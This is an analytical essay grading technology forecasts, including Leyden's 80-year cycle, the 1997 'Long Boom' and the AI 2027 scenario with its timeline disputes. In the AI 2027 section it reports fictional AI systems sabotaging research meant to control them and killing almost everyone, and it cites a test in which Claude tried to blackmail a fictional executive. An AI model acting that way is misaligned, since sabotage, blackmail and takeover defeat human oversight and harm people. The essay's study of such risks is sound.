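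On a logistic curve, the simplest S-shape, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the share of people who have not yet adopted, so it is highest at the start. Once 16% have adopted, it has fallen to 84% of its initial level. But the number of new users each year is 5.5 times as high at 16% as it was at 2.5%. Outsiders therefore see a sudden take-off, as Leyden says. The technology's growth has not suddenly changed, though, so a tipping point of this kind mostly marks when people notice it.

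His evidence for the three technologies consists of breakthroughs from about 15 years ago. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, easily beat hand-coded programs in an annual image-recognition contest. CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and easy tool for editing genes, appeared the same year. The price of solar modules fell by 80% over the 2010s. These are good reasons to expect adoption, but they don't measure how widely the technologies have been adopted.

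### Solar power, bioengineering and AI against the figures

Solar power is the easiest of the three to check. Solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, according to Argus Media, citing data from the energy think tank Ember. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) found that this increase met three-quarters of the growth in world electricity demand. PV Tech's *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025* puts the increases at 331 TWh in 2023, 479 in 2024 and 636 in 2025, or growth of about 25%, 29% and 30%. At those rates solar generation doubles roughly every three years, so Leyden is right that it has been growing exponentially.

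However, 2025 does not stand out in these figures. The 30% growth rate was the highest in eight years, so solar power had already grown that fast in the 2010s. Growth in its share may since have slowed. pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026) gives solar's share of world electricity as 5.6% in the first half of 2023, 8.9% in the first half of 2025 and just over 10% in the first half of 2026. The share therefore grew by about 26% a year from 2023 to 2025 and by roughly 15% over the following year. Growth on an S-curve would slow in this way, but a single half-year is weak evidence of a trend.

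The old energy system is not collapsing yet. Coal and gas supplied almost 55% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to GMK Center's *Solar energy is growing at a record pace worldwide* (2026), and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Fossil-fuel generation fell by 0.2%, which Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* treats as a milestone because growth in clean power caused the fall. But clean generation grew by 887 TWh and demand by 849 TWh, a difference of only about 0.1% of world electricity use.

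Bioengineering fits the forecast worst. Leyden told his San Francisco audience that all three technologies were "tipping", but in his essays he places bioengineering slightly behind AI and gives no figures for its use. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, in late 2023. To treat a patient with sickle-cell disease, doctors collect stem cells, send them to a laboratory for editing, and give chemotherapy before returning them. The American list price was $2.2 million. Industrial uses have also had setbacks. Amyris, a pioneer in making chemicals with engineered yeast, filed for bankruptcy in August 2023. This is compatible with the slow early part of an adoption curve, but Leyden says that part is ending.

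AI is the strongest example of a tipping point among Leyden's three technologies, but people were already adopting ChatGPT and its rivals quickly in 2023 and 2024. By his definition, two of the technologies had therefore tipped before 2025, and he gives no evidence that the third had tipped.

### Whether the technologies reinforce one another

Leyden calls the combination a "triple whammy". The idea of converging technologies is that inventions arriving together strengthen one another, so their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Biologists do use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, and solar farms can power data centres, but technologies can also compete. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) lists data centres among the causes of rising electricity demand. The margin in 2025 was only 38 TWh, so a little more demand from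 data centres would have kept fossil-fuel generation growing.

Adding technologies can make a forecast more persuasive while making it less probable. Suppose each of Leyden's three technologies has a 70% chance of transforming its field by 2050, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, but the chance that all three do is only 34%. Leyden's forecast is fairly safe if AI alone would be enough for a new era, but much riskier if the era depends on all three.

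### The 80-year cycle

Leyden's date comes mostly from American history. He identifies three periods of building that began in 1785, 1865 and 1945 and lasted about 25 years each. The first included the Louisiana Purchase, the second a transcontinental railway and free land for settlers, and the third the post-war boom. In *Why America Reinvents Itself Every 80 Years*, Leyden draws on three theories to explain the 80-year gaps between them.

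Leyden relies most on the generational theory that William Strauss and Neil Howe set out in *Generations* (1991) and *The Fourth Turning* (1997). They divided Anglo-American history into cycles of 80 to 100 years, each with four "turnings" of about 20 years. U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2026) explains the turnings as seasons. A new social order emerges from the last collapse in the High, or spring. People attack it on moral grounds in the Awakening, it weakens further in the Unraveling, and it breaks down in the Crisis. Strauss and Howe attribute this cycle to upbringing. For example, strictly raised children tend to become lenient parents, whose children take more risks. Four types of generation (Prophet, Nomad, Hero and Artist) therefore follow one another in a fixed order. Leyden thinks that America can reinvent itself when Prophets are elders, Nomads are in midlife, Heroes are young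 adults and Artists are children, as in 1945 and today.

Strauss and Howe expected the next Crisis to begin around 2005, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Fourth Turning*, and to end around 2026. Those dates would fit Leyden's scheme well. But Howe told Fortune (2023) that the Crisis had started with the financial crash of 2007–2008, and in his book of that year he moved its end to the early 2030s. By Howe's revised dates, 2025 falls within the Crisis, before the period of building begins.

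The theory also fits 1865 poorly. Strauss and Howe decided that the Civil War cycle had run short and produced no Hero generation, so one of Leyden's three cases lacks the alignment he considers essential.

Leyden borrows the economist Carlota Perez's idea that major technologies spread in two phases. In strategy+business's summary, investors spend about 30 years installing a technology, speculation leads to a financial crisis, and a period of wider prosperity follows as people put the technology to use. Leyden wrote in 2025 that AI had already been through installation, but only 13 years had passed since AlexNet and there had been no AI crash. Perez also counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. Leyden matches three of them to his reinventions and leaves out two, including the computer revolution.

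Leyden also cites Nikolai Kondratiev, a Russian economist whom Stalin had executed in 1938. Kondratiev described waves of economic growth lasting 40 to 60 years. Leyden matches the first, second and fourth waves to his three reinventions and skips the third. Such matches are easy to find, because if waves begin every 50 years, every date is within 25 years of the start of one.

### What three cases can show

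Three reinventions give only two gaps for estimating the cycle's length, and Leyden chose the dates in hindsight. He associates 1785 with the Constitutional Convention, which met in 1787. *Why 2025 Is the Most Pivotal Year* (2025), a viewer's notes on one of his videos, gives 1787 as the starting point. Starting from the Declaration of Independence in 1776 would give gaps of 89 and 80 years and put the next reinvention around 2030.

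If the gaps between reinventions vary at random around an average and follow a bell curve, two gaps are enough to calculate a 95% range for the third. Gaps of 78 and 80 years give a range of 57 to 101 years, which puts the next reinvention between 2002 and 2046. Gaps of 89 and 80 years give a range that starts before 1945 and ends after 2120. Leyden's own dates give two gaps of exactly 80 years and a range of zero width, but only because he chose 1785 as the first date.

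A rival cycle is also easy to construct. In his San Francisco talk, Leyden mentioned a populist backlash against the founders, the Progressive Era and the Reagan Revolution, but classed such changes as "revitalizations", a lesser category. Andrew Jackson won the presidency in 1828, Theodore Roosevelt in 1904 and Ronald Reagan in 1980. Those elections are 76 years apart, so the next in the series would be in 2056.

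Leyden also leaves the 1990s off his list. The internet spread, American productivity growth picked up and the federal budget moved into surplus, all about halfway through one of his cycles. If a boom like that can happen mid-cycle, the next boom will not necessarily mean that a new cycle has begun.

Another difficulty is that his three building periods all followed major wars. Socrates (2026), in *The Great Progression*, an interview with Leyden, objected that every American reinvention had involved bloodshed. The objection is moral, but it also weakens the forecast. When a war ends, soldiers return to work, families spend their savings, and the winners can rewrite the rules. Any of these might explain a boom, and America had no such war to recover from in 2025. The same arithmetic gives a very different result when applied to the wars themselves. The Revolutionary War began in 1775, the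 Civil War began in 1861, and America entered the Second World War in 1941. The average gap is 83 years, which would have put the next great war in 2024.

Strauss and Howe's version is harder to refute because it is more flexible. The futurist Bryan Alexander notes that they let the timing "wriggle", allow for "accidents" that do not fit the system, and insist that society's response matters more than the event. Almost any 20-year period also contains something that people could call a crisis.

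### The best case for a rough cycle

A looser version of the claim is easier to defend. The writer Aaron Renn sees a pattern of institutional resets in America every 75 to 80 years, but he attributes them to changing conditions that eventually produce crises the old arrangements cannot handle, rather than to a cycle. If he is right, the age of a country's institutions is a rough guide to how well they fit current conditions. Officials designed many post-war institutions for a younger population and a different economy, and few people who remember the reasons for those designs are still alive. Predicting when institutions will fail would require more direct evidence of their condition than their age. Peter Turchin, who studies historical data, has tried to assess the condition of societies with measured indicators.

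Strauss and Howe also deserve some credit for their record. Supply Side Liberal (2018) calls their theory "almost too good to be true" but says their predictions did very well after 1997. A serious crisis began within three years of 2005. If crises on that scale start about once every 30 years, one would start within three years of any chosen date by chance about 21% of the time. If the theory made such a crisis almost certain, someone who had given the theory a 5% chance of being true should raise that to about 20%. The increase should be smaller if other events, such as the attacks of September 2001, could also have counted as the start.

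This gives some reason to expect trouble and reform at some point in the early twenty-first century, but little reason to expect them in a particular year or to think the reforms will go well.

### Scoring "The Long Boom"

"The Long Boom", by Leyden and the futurist Peter Schwartz, was the cover story of Wired in July 1997. On the cover, Wired promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. The article is written as a history of 1980 to 2020, told from the future. In it, five waves of technology (personal computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy) combine with open markets to produce a global boom. Leyden now says the forecast largely came true. Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, calls the article's central idea a "smug neoliberal fantasy". The article gives enough dates for readers to check the forecast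 themselves.

| Date | Forecast in 1997 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Iridium completes its satellite phone network | Service began that November; bankruptcy followed in 1999 | Right |
| 1999 | Europe adopts the euro | Eleven countries did | Right |
| 2000 | Online sales reach $10 billion | They passed $25 billion in the United States alone | Right, but too low |
| 2001 | The Human Genome Project is complete | Draft published in 2001, project finished in 2003 | Close |
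| 2002 | Teledesic runs a global satellite internet | The company never built it | Wrong |
| 2002 | A free-trade agreement unites the Americas | Talks failed | Wrong |
| 2005 | World growth reaches 6% a year | About 5% | Wrong |
| 2005 | Connections fit for video are common in rich countries | Broadband was spreading fast | Close |
| 2005 | China absorbs Taiwan | It did not | Wrong |
| 2008 | Hydrogen cars cause oil prices to collapse | Oil hit a record in July, then fell because of the financial crisis | Wrong |
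| 2010 | Intel builds a chip with a billion transistors | It did so in 2006 | Right, but early |
| 2012 | Scientists perfect a gene therapy for cancer | Some blood cancers became treatable from 2017 | Wrong |
| 2015 | Engineers can reliably build objects atom by atom | They cannot do so as a manufacturing method | Wrong |
| 2020 | China has the largest economy | Yes by purchasing power, no at market exchange rates | Depends on the measure |
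| 2020 | Almost all new cars are hybrids, mostly using hydrogen | Fewer than one new car in 1,000 used hydrogen | Wrong |
| 2020 | Four astronauts land on Mars | Nobody has gone | Wrong |

Of these 16 forecasts, six were right or close, nine were wrong, and the result for one depends on the measure used. All six successes were due by 2010, and several concerned projects under way in 1997. For example, Iridium was already launching satellites, and European governments had agreed on a timetable for the euro.

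The growth forecast matters most, because the social improvements the article predicted depend on it. Growth of 6% a year would have multiplied the world economy by 4.3 in 25 years. According to International Monetary Fund figures, growth averaged about 3.5% from 1998 to 2022, which multiplied the economy by 2.4. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the authors' 1999 book was based on sustainable growth of 4% to 6%, so actual growth fell short of even the lower figure.

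The article did better on the general direction of computing and on Asia. Schwartz and Leyden correctly expected the internet to become the main medium of the new century and a great many Asians to escape poverty. But the cover's promises of freedom and a better environment failed. Freedom House recorded a global decline in political rights and civil liberties in every year from 2006 to 2022, and global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1997 and 2022.

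Some of Leyden and Schwartz's worst forecasts in 1997 were about biology and energy, the fields behind two of the three technologies in the Great Progression. They expected both to take off around 2000, with hydrogen as the main new fuel for cars. Clean energy took off later, largely through solar panels and batteries.

### The ten spoilers

A sidebar listed ten things that could cut the boom short. The list spread widely on social media after the Covid pandemic, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed it was genuine. Open Culture (2021) judged that all ten had come true to some degree.

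*WIRED magazine predicts the 21st century... in 1997* (Belshaw) gives a short version of the list, with ten spoilers. Four had clearly happened by 2022: China and the United States became open rivals, Russia turned into a kleptocracy, energy prices soared, and a plague killed millions of people. Three more happened in part. Terrorism increased, but crime fell in many rich countries. Climate change damaged harvests, but world food production kept growing. Productivity growth was disappointing after about 2005, though the new technologies were hardly a "bust". The other three did not happen: the European Union gained more members than it lost, pollution did not cause a surge in cancer, and no cultural backlash stopped progress.

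Schwartz and Leyden deserve credit for imagining these dangers in an optimistic year, but they gave them no dates or probabilities. They could therefore cite the article if the boom succeeded and the sidebar if it failed. The list also implies more doubt than the cover suggested. If ten independent spoilers each had a 20% chance of happening, and any one of them would end the boom, the boom would have only an 11% chance of surviving. For it to have an even chance, the probability of each spoiler would have to be about 7%.

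Schwartz and Leyden could reply that they were not making a prediction. Their article calls itself a scenario, and the introduction to its sidebar, which the blogger Jason Kottke reproduces, describes the boom as "one possible future". According to Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022), Schwartz has since said that a futurist should not aim to get everything right. That is a reasonable defence of the errors, but it also means that Leyden cannot count the article as a successful prediction. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf is surprised that Wired's old optimists are still making predictions and claiming to have been right all along.

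### Whether the two forecasts are compatible

The 1997 and 2025 forecasts divide history differently. In 1997 Leyden and Schwartz described two 40-year eras, 1940 to 1980 and 1980 to 2020, and compared the shift to a networked economy with the earlier shift from farming to industry. In the 2025 scheme, a single era lasts from 1945 to 2025, and the changes that began around 1980 do not count as a reinvention. In his San Francisco talk, Leyden showed a chart that moved the Long Boom to 2000–2025, and he said the boom was "not the same scale" as the present change.

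Perez's two phases can reconcile the schemes if the Long Boom was when companies installed chips, networks and data centres, and the Great Progression is when society uses them. Leyden makes a similar point about cars, which needed about 40 years of road building and oil drilling before Americans could build suburbs around them. This reading is plausible as a history of computing, because companies could not have trained large language models without the chips and the text accumulated on the internet.

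But Schwartz and Leyden expected more than an installation phase before 2020. They forecast a complete overhaul of American schools starting in 2000, a reinvention of government in the following decade, and the gradual break-up of the underclass. In the new book, Leyden again promises that education and government will be transformed, this time with tenfold improvements. If both still need rebuilding, the social part of the 1997 forecast failed, while much of its forecast about computers and networks came true. Leyden's record therefore gives readers more reason to trust him on the spread of AI than on how society will reorganise around it.

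## Daniel Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of AI, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT's release. He distrusts stories that start from their ending, because the author arranges events to reach it, so he wrote this one forwards, a year at a time. Schwartz and Leyden had told the story of their Long Boom as a history, looking back from a prosperous 2020. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, and led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. By December 2026, readers could compare nearly all of the first scenario and the early part of the second with actual events.

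### Writing the future forwards

Kokotajlo began with a history of 2022. He then treated those events as having happened and asked what would follow in 2023, and he repeated this up to 2026. At each step he gave specific details, such as the size of the largest model, its cost and what people used it for. He admitted to making up a good deal, and sometimes kept an event that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better.

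Conditioning each year on the one before keeps the story consistent, since a writer who gives people capable AI assistants in one year has to account for their effects in the next. It also carries mistakes forward, because an error about 2023 becomes a premise for 2024. One reader suspected that chapter length also biases the story, since a writer asked for two-year chapters might tell much the same story at half the speed.

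Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge quickly from his scenario. He challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that had done better. That is a fair way to rank forecasters, but even the best scenario could be mostly wrong.

### Capability and investment

Kokotajlo's most accurate predictions were about what models would be able to do. For 2022 he predicted that companies would tune large models to hold conversations, and that the chatbots would be fun but erratic. ChatGPT appeared that November, though it could not yet handle images, which he had expected chatbots to do by then. He described models that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, a method now called chain-of-thought reasoning. He also predicted that by 2025 researchers would focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before answering.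 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to do this, in September 2024.

His timing was less reliable. In his scenario for 2024, the notes still often turn into gibberish, which was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that year. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero had already finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. In the scenario, the methods developed for Diplomacy then lead to the first really useful assistants in 2026. Useful assistants did arrive, but Cicero had little to do with them. Companies trained them largely on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Kokotajlo mentions programming only in passing. He also wrote that self-driving cars were not coming soon, but by late 2024 Waymo was selling more than 150,000 driverless rides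 a week.

Kokotajlo predicted that training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, and that America and China would be competing over chips, with export controls, by 2024. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and the American export controls began in October 2022.

His forecast for 2024 is harder to grade because he was right about the size of the models but wrong about what companies were doing. He wrote that nobody would train a substantially bigger model that year, and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In June 2024 that was the research group Epoch AI's central estimate for the largest run to date. But he thought companies would stop there and refine the models they had. OpenAI released the much larger GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it must have been working on it in 2024. The biggest American technology companies also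 invested more than $200 billion that year, much of it in data centres.

### Products and social effects

Kokotajlo correctly predicted that 2023 would bring "insane" hype and many apps that did not work. He expected the hype to fade in 2024 because most people who wanted chatbots would already be using them, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. His forecast that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, mostly for practical help, came true early.

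The social forecasts were the weakest. In the scenario, political campaigns use persuasive AI heavily before "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris ran but lost. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own AI censorship and propaganda. China and Russia already controlled much of what their citizens could read in 2021, but most people in Western countries still share the same few large platforms.

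Kokotajlo also predicted that chatbots would learn to complain about their own suffering, because users find this more interesting than denials. Microsoft's Bing chatbot did something similar in February 2023. That October, however, Kokotajlo reversed the forecast because he now thought a few large companies would control the best models and could all train them to avoid the subject without losing customers.

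Two of his social predictions were largely accurate. He predicted that researchers would set traps to see whether AI systems misbehave, and that the results would be alarming but confusing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in such a test. He also predicted that AI would not have measurably accelerated world economic growth by 2026, and that its winners and losers would resemble those of earlier technologies.

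Kokotajlo revealed in a later review that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over, with a technological singularity following by about 2029. He had stopped at 2026 because the takeover was difficult to write. Without that chapter, a reader could take the scenario as a forecast of gradual change. People who expected advanced AI to take another 20 years had told him that the published chapters seemed about right, without noticing where the story was going. His good record on 2022 to 2026 supports his view of how AI would develop, but it is much weaker evidence about an abrupt transition, since he never published the chapter containing it.

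### A second attempt with a shorter horizon

In spring 2023 a member of the team that runs the online forum LessWrong tried the same exercise in "What 2025 looks like". Kokotajlo had looked five years ahead, but the writer could not imagine that far and covered only the rest of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The writer aimed for a story that felt "quite plausible" rather than the most likely one, and paid more attention to adoption, politics and jobs than Kokotajlo had.

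The forecasts for products were reasonable. No model clearly surpassed GPT-4 in 2023, and companies added chatbots to search engines, office software and shopping sites. In the scenario, GPT-5 arrives in 2024 and disappoints people. The real GPT-5 did disappoint many users, but it came out in August 2025. In the scenario, GPT-6 follows in early 2025 and can run most of a person's daily affairs, but no GPT-6 came out then.

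The forecasts about society failed badly despite the short horizon. In the scenario, AI takes up more than a fifth of the 2024 presidential debates, but it barely came up in the real one between Harris and Donald Trump. The scenario also gives schools larger classes and fewer teachers by 2025. One reader came much closer to what happened, objecting that school systems do not adapt so quickly and that teachers would mostly be trying to stop pupils from using AI for homework.

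Unemployment in the scenario reaches 10% to 20% in 2025. Another reader offered to bet up to $600 that the American rate would stay below 10% in every month of that year. The writer declined, explaining that the figure was part of a scenario that had not seemed too unlikely, not a prediction to bet on. The rate stayed below 5%. A scenario can look like a set of forecasts, and offering a bet is a quick way to find out whether its author would defend it as one.

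### Why detail lowers probability

Like the five premises of the argument for a new era, the steps of a scenario are less probable together than individually. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. So a scenario can be unlikely even if its author is right that each step is likely.

The figure of 11% also depends on the steps being independent, but steps in a scenario often share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is fast, and that each step has a 95% chance of happening if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is not. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all ten happen is now about 31%. The probability of an AI scenario may therefore depend mostly on one or two assumptions, and the other details matter less than their number suggests.

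Choosing the most likely event at every point also leaves a scenario with too few shocks, as Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, explains in *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. If some shocking event has a 3% chance each month, the best guess for any month is that nothing shocking happens, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more strange events, although critics would then have attacked each one as improbable.

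### From AI programmers to superintelligence

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, which predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on AI systems able to speed up its own research.

In 2025, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they help OpenBrain improve its software 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027 they do almost all of its programming, and China steals the leading model. The systems then take over the rest of AI research, including the choice of experiments. Since each generation helps build a better one, progress accelerates, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI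 much better than the best people at every mental task.

During 2027 the staff find signs that the AI systems are sabotaging research meant to control them. Someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the team considered more likely, the company races on. In 2028 AI-run factories build robots that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, a delay of a few months is enough to make the systems safe.

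In the scenario, AI systems rather than people reorganise society. Almost nothing in it depends on ordinary firms adopting AI quickly, because the decisive changes take place inside one company, and AI systems later build a new industrial economy themselves. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would therefore not delay the changes inside the company. Building the new economy requires machines, mines and power stations as well as intelligence, so the forecast of an industrial explosion within about a year is a separate and bolder claim.

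### Where the date 2027 came from

When the team started writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2027. According to Lifland, he thought AI was already good at most short tasks and mainly needed training on long ones. The team wrote the story period by period, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played the companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

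They calculated the growth of computing power early and built it into the story. Most of the work on the timeline model, which estimates when AI can replace programmers, came later. By then, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the scenario. Lifland says the model therefore served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. A model is weaker evidence for a year if its authors built it after choosing that year.

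By publication, Kokotajlo's own median had moved later. The team kept 2027 because most of them still considered it about the most likely single year, which can be earlier than the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 12%, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029 because the total first passes 50% then. Many people took the title as a firm prediction, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario to correct this.

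### The dispute over the timeline model

The model extrapolates growth in the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, until AI can do the work of the best programmers. In an important version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The argument for this is that a skilled programmer has no maximum task length, so the horizon of an AI system that catches up must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling rate.

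In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the model. The main objection was that the accelerating curve largely produces the early date by itself. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon reaches infinity after 50 months, however capable the systems were at the start. If programmers become replaceable at a horizon of 128 hours, systems starting at one hour get there in 26 months, and systems starting at about one minute get there in 37. A starting horizon 64 times shorter therefore delays the date by only 11 months, compared with 30 months if the doubling time stayed at five months.

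The model therefore gives little reason to expect an early date unless one already expects growth to accelerate. Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed the criticism with titotal before and after publication and corrected several errors, including one in a graph they had shared widely, whose curve did not match the model's output. They replaced the model at the end of 2025. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough or how strongly growth should accelerate.

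The first model put the arrival of a superhuman programmer in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for mistakes he had not found.

The team now prefers to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put it at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that programmers become replaceable at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date in spring 2028. But he considered 1.04, the low end of a measured range, a rough lower bound for current uplift, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. The newer method has a clearer endpoint, but uncertainty about current uplift still shifts the date by about two years.

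### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
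| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its closest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was especially inaccurate. The best score was 72% when the team wrote the scenario, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. AI's contribution to research was well behind schedule, largely because the team decided its starting estimate had been too high.

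The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and weighting all 15 equally gives 75%. The team preferred to average by category, which gives a lower figure. The graph error also affects the grade, because time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which superhuman programmers arrived in early 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published.

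Most of the descriptive predictions held up. Agents that could order a meal or book a trip did not become popular, while programming agents spread quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found reality only about a month behind the scenario that autumn, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The team admitted that several of them described things that were already true in April 2025.

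The team then used the grade to adjust the dates. In the scenario, the rapid acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and lasts one year. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and last until mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The 2026 grades and the return to 2027

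By August 2026 the team estimated that the actual pace was 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Part of the change in the estimate may come from using a different set of predictions, since the team dropped those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", had described events well. The next chapter, in which the Chinese government merges its AI companies' projects and commits its resources to them, had not come true. The largest error on a measurable quantity was in public opinion, where the survey the team had chosen showed no rise in the importance people gave to AI.

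The forecasts for the main milestones moved much more than these grades. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets a similar but harder test, which covers the whole research staff.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
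| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Moved by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, celebrated the move to later dates. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025), he wrote that human-level AI was not coming in 2027 and that Kokotajlo no longer expected it this decade. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reversed much of the delay in April 2026. A year after Marcus's post, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues returned to a forecast of 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

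The main reason was an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. In even their most aggressive model, built on Kokotajlo's assumptions, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4%.

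One such surprise does not refute the model, but the team is looking for what it got wrong. The new estimate also comes from one company, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found convincing. The team published quickly and warned that its calculations might contain errors.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his argument on figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. On real research work, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. *AI 2027* had overestimated this length by a factor of more than 100, though Naam acknowledges that its authors had warned of a gap between tests and real work. He also cites economists who attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to higher spending, whereas METR ruled out computing power as the explanation.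 Both sets of findings could be accurate if AI speeds up research by doing many short tasks. The acceleration would then be real, but AI might still be some way from replacing the researchers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The team's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. This makes it harder to grade, because a later arrival will not show that the forecast was wrong if companies or governments slow the work.

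### What a detailed scenario is good for

A scenario with dates lets people check a forecast long before its deadline. By the end of 2025, readers of *AI 2027* could see that programming agents were spreading roughly on schedule but that test scores were not keeping to it. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* lists the evidence for and against each prediction, and what would change its verdict. Adjusting the whole scenario's timeline to a single speed is more questionable. This makes sense for revenue or computing power, which can grow faster or slower than predicted, but not for events that may never happen, such as China's government merging the country's AI projects.

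Writing out the steps can also expose a gap in an argument. The *AI 2027* team wanted a hopeful ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but they failed to write one they found realistic because the rivalry between America and China left too little time. Such a path may still exist, and the team took up the problem in a later scenario, *AI 2040*.

Marcus is right that events will almost certainly not follow *AI 2027* exactly. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree, and they gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that their fictional AI systems develop. The same objection applies to every detailed story, including one in which little changes, so it cannot refute the central claim about automated research.

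Detail does make a story more persuasive, however. Lifland hoped that a scenario would feel more urgent to readers than an abstract argument, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a simple claim contained in it, but it can't be, because the story comes true only if the claim does. The forecasts that accompany the story are therefore a better guide to what its authors believe. In November 2026 they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. That forecast does not cover how soon employers would use it.

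## Forecasts drawn from trends in computing power and AI performance

Some forecasters start from a measured trend, extend it, and then explain what its future values would mean, whereas the *AI 2027* team wrote a story first and built most of its timeline model afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known trend-based forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024, two months after he left OpenAI. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

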